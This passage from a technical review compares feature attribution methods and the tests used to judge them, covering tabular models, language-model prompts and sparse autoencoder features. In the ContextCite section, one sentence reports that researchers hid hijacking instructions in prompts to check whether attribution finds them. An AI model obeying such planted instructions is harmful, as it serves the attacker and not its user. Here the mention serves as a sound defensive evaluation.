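The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test adds features to an empty input in the same order. In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃ at (1,1,1), Shapley values, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all rank x₁ first. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and then removing either x₂ or x₃ lowers it to 0. Deletion therefore cannot show whether x₂ and x₃ should get 1/2 each, as Shapley values give them, or 2/3 and 1/3, as Integrated Gradients does.

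The replacement value matters even for a linear model. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal when features are replaced with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when random noise is added. In the investor's model, the contributions predict which investment matters more when each is set to zero, and the slopes predict which matters more when each grows by a dollar.

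Picard and colleagues also scored more than 15 methods on an image network and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. It may therefore give the highest score to whichever method most quickly makes the image resemble the training data again. None of the usual replacements removed information well without producing strange images. Picard and colleagues propose using an artificial image as the replacement, designed for each network so that the network's last internal layer stays inactive.

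**Retraining after removal.** The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test avoids strange inputs by training a new model without the top-scoring features and measuring how much worse it performs. Krishna and colleagues note that many users can't do this because they have no access to the model. The test also measures the new model rather than the one being explained. In the earlier example, a model outputs x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂. Suppose we add an unrelated feature x₃. Marginal replacement credits only x₁, while conditional replacement credits x₁ and x₂ equally. If researchers remove the top two features in the conditional ranking, they remove both copies, and the new model has nothing to learn from. If they use the marginal ranking, they may remove x₁ and x₃, and the new model can do just as well with x₂. ROAR would favour the conditional scores, although the original model never used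 x₂.

**Infidelity.** This test changes several features at once and uses the scores to predict the result. It multiplies each score by the change in its feature, adds the products, and averages the squared difference between this sum and the actual change in output. Lower is better. The table applies it to the running example, first with small random changes (normal, with standard deviation 0.1) and then with every combination of features set to zero:

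| Scores | Small changes | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (2, 2, 1) | 0.001 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion (2, 1, 1) | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients (2, 2/3, 1/3) | 0.023 | 0.14 |
| Shapley values (2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.026 | 0.13 |

The two versions rank the four methods in opposite orders, so a benchmark that reports "infidelity" without describing the changes it made omits the detail that determines the result.

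**Models with known answers.** Researchers can also build a problem in which they know which features matter, but designing the data alone is not enough. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100% accuracy on its training images while ignoring half of the objects meant to determine the label. They therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of certain colours and output the most common colour.

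Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed the test only when the reference was the images' true background colour, a very dark grey, so background pixels received no credit. Both failed with black, the usual default. LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check the other tests. When the network responded predictably to colours it had not been designed for, insertion's ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking, and deletion's had 0.61. When they made it respond unpredictably to those colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

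Even when a test has a known answer, its designer had to decide what counts as correct. Koenen and Wright object to benchmarks that use gradients as the correct answer when evaluating methods meant to divide an output among features. Such a benchmark would mark the correct contributions in the investor example as wrong.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer ask whether someone could reconstruct a model's predictions from its explanations. For each feature, they plot its scores on many training examples against its values and average them into a curve. To predict the model's output for a new example, they read each curve at the example's value for that feature and add the results to a constant. If the scores describe how the model uses its features, these sums should be close to its real outputs.

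They measured closeness by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. They used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four types of model. For comparison they included two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects add up changes in the prediction over small intervals of a feature. On the real datasets the averages were:

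| Method | Curves as they are | Curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP's lead over LIME shrinks from 0.26 to 0.06 when each curve can be multiplied by a constant. Most of LIME's deficit therefore came from scale, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute to the penalty that shrinks its coefficients. The size of LIME's scores would still mislead a user who reads them as amounts.

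SHAP's lead over partial dependence appears only when features depend on each other. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if features are independent, adding the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive prediction. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse every time, by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, with an average lead of 0.096 across all 13. Partial dependence runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values, which can distort its curves when features are correlated. SHAP's scores also use such combinations, but its curves average the scores of real examples. As a check, the researchers averaged the model's own predictions in the same way, without using an explanation method, and this did worse than SHAP.

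The test favours scores that behave like separate effects and gives no credit for correctly describing an interaction. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature's Shapley value is x₁x₂/2, which averages zero whether that feature is 1 or −1. Both curves are therefore flat, and R² is zero even though the scores are correct. The study did not include gradient methods.

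Averaging the total scores of similar examples to predict a new output would not test SHAP, because completeness fixes each total no matter how SHAP divides it among the features.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the tests. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or by shuffling each curve's values, and counted how often each measure preferred the intact version. Chance is 50%:

| Measure | Intact preferred to noisy | Intact preferred to shuffled |
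|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 96% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 89% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 33% | 28% |

The noise here was as large as the variation in the curve. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and correlates the change in output with the sum of those features' scores. It did at least as well as the rebuilt predictions, and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their measure is better.

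Infidelity usually rated the shuffled explanation as better. According to Selbæk and Hammer, this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the scores, and infidelity responds mainly to those sizes. Another possible reason is that they used a version of the test that makes small changes to the inputs. That version suits explanations that give slopes, but theirs gave contributions.

Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features. Noise often makes one feature stand out by accident, so both measures tend to improve when an explanation gets worse. They may show whether an explanation is easy to read, but a benchmark should not count them as evidence that the explanation is right. Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. It detected the damage because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, but a method that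 always returned the same scores would get a perfect result.

### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. If two lenders' models both reject an applicant, SHAP may attribute the rejection mostly to income in one model and mostly to debt in the other, and both explanations may be correct. The theorem about rankings of correlated features describes one way this happens.

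In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and kept only the examples for which all five predicted the same class. Two models' SHAP scores for the same example had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 35% of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

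For some COMPAS defendants whom a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rated high-risk, prior convictions had the largest share of the scores in the tree-based model and age had the largest in the logistic regression. In census data, sex was often among the logistic regression's top three features but not the tree-based model's. An audit could therefore raise a concern about one model but not the other, even for people who received the same prediction from both.

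Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, since trees can represent interactions and a linear model cannot. The main control for this claim is weak because it compared two tree-based models that were probably identical. They were trained on the same data with different random seeds and had a correlation of exactly 1, but the seed does not affect training under the software's default settings. The boundary between model types is also less sharp for neural networks, since two of them had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based model.

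Part of the gap may come from the explanation method. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the two methods can estimate different value functions. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both types of model on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The models also agreed only on the predicted class, so one could give a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99.

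A lender that has trained several candidate models can check how much an explanation depends on which one it chooses. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations over all pairs of models for a given applicant. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well elsewhere.

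*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) found much less disagreement among models whose errors were within 15% of the best model's, a group known as a Rashomon set. With SHAP, the top feature differed between two models in 10% of cases for house prices and 12% for wine quality. With LIME, it differed in 3% and under 1%. All the models were tree-based, and the researchers compared only the top feature, so these low rates are compatible with Thackshanaramana's higher ones.

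Spieker and colleagues then tested whether the differences were real. They expected that if two models had different top features, each would respond more strongly than the other when its own top feature shifted by a fixed amount. For SHAP, this did not happen in 76% of the disagreements about house prices and 66% of those about wine, so they suspected that many of the differences came from SHAP and not from the models. But a fixed shift measures sensitivity, while SHAP measures contributions relative to average inputs. And in a tree-based model, a shift that crosses no threshold has no effect, however much the feature contributed.

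Spieker and colleagues leave open why LIME's explanations agree almost perfectly across the models. The models may share one dominant feature, or LIME may smooth away the differences between them, as it may have smoothed away the effect of the bins in Patel's experiment. Patel proposes narrowing LIME's kernel to see whether that effect appears. The same experiment on a Rashomon set could show whether LIME had been smoothing away differences between the models.

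## How well do the methods carry over to language models?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. To explain a response, an attribution method treats the prompt's tokens, or larger pieces such as sentences, as the features. The user must first choose a single number to represent the response and define what counts as removing a piece of text.

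### Turning a response into one number

The usual choice is the probability of the original response. For a response r₁, …, r_n to a prompt p,

log P(response | p) = Σₜ log P(rₜ | p, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

For each altered prompt, the program feeds the model the original response and records these probabilities, without generating new text. A score therefore measures how much a piece of the prompt raised the probability of this response, but doesn't show what the model would have written without that piece.

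Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are linear, so a prompt token's score for the whole response is the sum of its scores for the response's tokens. To explain one sentence of the response, a user adds up only the scores for that sentence's tokens. But those scores are computed with the earlier part of the response held fixed. If the first sentence copies a date from a document in the prompt and the second repeats it, removing the document may hardly affect the second sentence, because the date is still in the first.

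*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, which generates a new response for each altered prompt and measures how similar its wording is to that of the original response. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. However, two responses can have nearly the same wording and opposite meanings, such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe". A token's score is the average similarity with the token minus the average without it. If all combinations of tokens are equally likely, this score is the Banzhaf value, which can differ from the Shapley value when three or more tokens interact.

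*MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the documents that a search system gives to a language model. The scores were unstable when another model judged a new answer for each set of documents. *MaxShapley* instead splits the original answer into key points and has a model judge how well each document supports each point. This makes the scores steadier, but they measure support, which *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from cause. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the sentence caused the false statement even though no source supports it.

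*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. Shapley's theorem applies once the user chooses a number to represent the response, but it doesn't determine which number to choose.

### What happens to the remaining words

Removing a word can change what the other words mean, whereas removing an applicant's income leaves their age unchanged. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where hiding "never" turns a positive review into a negative one. Methods that score words separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails".

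Suppose a sentiment model returns 1 for the full sentence, −1 if only one of those two words is present and 0 if both are missing. Each word alone lowers the output by 1, and the pair has an interaction of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. Each word's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the interaction, or −1 + 3/2 = 1/2. The two scores correctly divide the rise from 0 to 1, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

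Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete text, while Kang and colleagues replace it with a mask token. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) replace phrases with neutral ones. Their example is the sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter", which the financial model FinBERT scores at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their reference sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which sum to the difference of 0.98 between the two scores. Chen and Guo prove that a word can't get a negative score if it never lowers the output compared with its replacement, whatever the other words are. "Strong" probably meets this condition, but "fails" does not.

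Another approach averages over everything that could have stood in the token's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a token's score as

A = log [P(response | prompt) / Σ_w P(response | prompt with w in that position) · P(w | rest of the prompt)]

where w runs over the whole vocabulary. This is occlusion with conditional replacement, applied to the log-probability of the response. Suppose only two words fit a position, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and they give the response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The first word scores log(0.5/0.42) ≈ 0.17 and the second log(0.1/0.42) ≈ −1.44. A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with the words that usually fit there.

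If the rest of the prompt makes a word certain, the word scores zero, even if deleting it would change the response. The method also needs a million model runs for a 20-token prompt when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, although Shilpika and colleagues suggest reducing this by trying only the most likely replacements.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training. A sentence in the prompt may therefore score near zero because the model already contained the same information and can still use it when the sentence is removed.

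### Gradients with respect to embeddings

Gradient methods don't require removing words, but they give a separate score to each number in a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token), and the user has to combine these scores. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient is (3, 4). Gradient×Input multiplies each number by its gradient to get 6 and −4, which sum to 2. Another common method adds the absolute values of the gradient, which gives 7. This total measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the embedding, but it can't show whether the token made the response more or less likely.

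Integrated Gradients can still satisfy completeness if the user sums the attributions over the embedding dimensions, but most points on its path don't correspond to any word. Chen and Guo prefer Shapley values for this reason.

The main advantage of gradients is speed. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per review and Integrated Gradients took 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, took 45.2 seconds.

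### ContextCite: a surrogate for prompts with parts removed

ContextCite adapts LIME to the documents in a prompt, usually with sentences as features. It deletes random sets of sentences, with every set equally likely, and computes the probability p of the original response each time. It uses the Lasso to fit a linear surrogate to log(p/(1 − p)), and the surrogate's coefficients are the scores. Apart from the Lasso's shrinkage, a sentence's score is its average effect when about half of the others are missing, as with LIME's very wide kernel.

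Using the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p can remove an interaction. Suppose each of two sentences multiplies the odds of the response by 9, and the probability is 0.5 with neither sentence, 0.9 with one and 0.988 with both. On the probability scale, the first sentence adds 0.4 and the second adds only 0.088, so the interaction is about −0.31. On the logit scale, each sentence adds 2.2 and there is no interaction.

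In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences using 32 altered prompts, whereas occlusion would need 98 prompts. Fewer prompts are enough because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, and the Lasso sets most coefficients to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. ContextCite, using 32 altered prompts, matched or beat scores based on occlusion, gradient size, similarity of meaning, and attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Attention weights did nearly as well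 as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

The second test favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its surrogate to random deletions of the same kind. More direct evidence comes from prompts where the researchers hid an instruction meant to hijack the response. ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

### Searching for a few interactions

A linear surrogate can't represent "never fails". Scoring every group of words is impractical, since 100 words form about 79 million groups of up to five. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few groups matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group, that change sign whenever one word in the group appears or disappears. With s = 1 for a word that is present and −1 for one that is absent, the "never fails" example becomes

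f = −1/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 + 3s₁s₂/4

The largest coefficient belongs to the pair. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It can then identify the groups with large coefficients from the pattern of changes in the output, without searching through every group.

SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 features, but it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features and groups of up to five features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs for randomly masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees.

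One of Kang and colleagues' examples alters the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

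Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reproduced outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores had an R² below 0 on such a test, worse than always predicting the average. Exact Shapley values can also score below 0. If a model multiplies three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each, and adding them up to predict the eight outputs gives an R² of −0.90. The best additive formula, fitted to those eight outputs by least squares, reaches 0.43. Butler and colleagues therefore compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso, a stronger competitor on this test, and still found an improvement of roughly 15% to 25%.

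There is other evidence that few interactions matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) measured interactions in models from several developers and found that most were negligible. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's output for every masked version of a prompt. But ten words can be grouped in 1,024 ways, so 5% is still about 51 interactions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers find complex interactions between words hard to interpret.

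### Comparing methods on the same prompts

Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with Gradient×Input, GradientSHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They used seven prompts and six models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The four tests were infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness (how far the output falls without the top tokens) and sufficiency (how well the top tokens alone preserve it). In most cases their score did better than the other methods or nearly as well. Seven prompts are too few for a reliable ranking, and the deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, which is close to how their score treats missing tokens.

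Huang and Chan found a flaw in two popular tests of attribution methods, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS, the sufficiency test, keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to between 0 and 1, and sets the embeddings of the rest to zero. It then measures how closely the model's next-token probabilities match the originals. If a method gives every token a high score, the test keeps more of the text, so the method can do well without identifying the important words.

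Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen for each method so that they all keep the same share of the text on average. For example, α = 1/2 turns scores of 0.25 and 0.81 into 0.5 and 0.9, so the average share kept rises from 53% to 70%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

The table ranks eight methods on sufficiency for film reviews. The original test used Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives each method's range of ranks on that model and Mistral-7B after the correction. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

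| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original rank | Rank with equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 1 | 3–5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 3 | 4–7 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 4 (tie) | 4–5 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 4 (tie) | 6–7 |
| Gradient×Input | 19 | 6 | 3–6 |
| Attention | 17 | 7 | 1–2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 8 | 1–2 |

Random scores had ranked second only because they kept the most words. With equal amounts of text, random scores rank last, and the two methods that had ranked lowest move to the top.

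Across all five datasets, which included open-ended writing, no method was clearly best on sufficiency. The seven methods scored within 0.02 of one another on each model, and a baseline of random scores was at least 0.06 lower. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of network layers Grad-ELLM used according to its results on these same tests. They ran Integrated Gradients with only 16 steps, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

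Random scores even beat attention and Value Zeroing on comprehensiveness for one of the two smaller models, and beat the plain gradient and Gradient×Input for the other. Most methods did better than random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods score the most important words wrongly or the models need more context.

The original tests are still in use. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method scores highest on Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and that Integrated Gradients often scores low or negative. Those differences could partly reflect how much text each method kept.

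### Scoring features inside the model

Researchers also apply attribution to a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many features in the set respond to a recognisable concept. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the internal features that affect what a model writes.

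They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, using each feature's average as its baseline. Then they steered the language model by increasing one feature's activity at a time, and recorded how this shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

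The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering, over 116 features:

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier: all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear classifier: its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network: Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network: Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

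The correlations with the size of the effect (0.256, 0.278 and 0.279) were statistically significant, but the ranking by score accounts for only about 7% to 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect. None of the three methods reliably predicted the effect's direction. Their rankings on the neural network correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between the methods was not evidence that their scores reflect what affects the language model's output.

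The failure on direction has a simple explanation for the linear classifier. A feature's score for one review is its weight times its distance from the average of 100 training reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 other reviews, which gives

weight × (average activity in the 2,000 reviews − average activity in the 100 reviews)

Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly random. Steering also increases a feature, so its effect depends on the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The classifier's weights are slopes, and they predicted the direction of the effect better than any of the contribution scores did.

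Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared each review's own SHAP scores with the effects of switching off its active features. The correlations with direction were still only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, so averaging is not the only problem. The scores explain the classifiers rather than GPT-2, the model that the interventions change. A classifier can use a feature that accompanies positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP could then describe the classifier correctly and still fail to predict the effect on GPT-2.

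Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a sentiment clause, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others fairly well, scoring 0.792, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word, SHAP scored only 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect.

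A researcher looking for the features inside a language model that cause its output should apply these methods to that output, not to the output of a classifier trained on the model's activations. Even then, a high score only suggests that a feature is a cause. To test this, the researcher has to change the feature and measure how the model's output changes.
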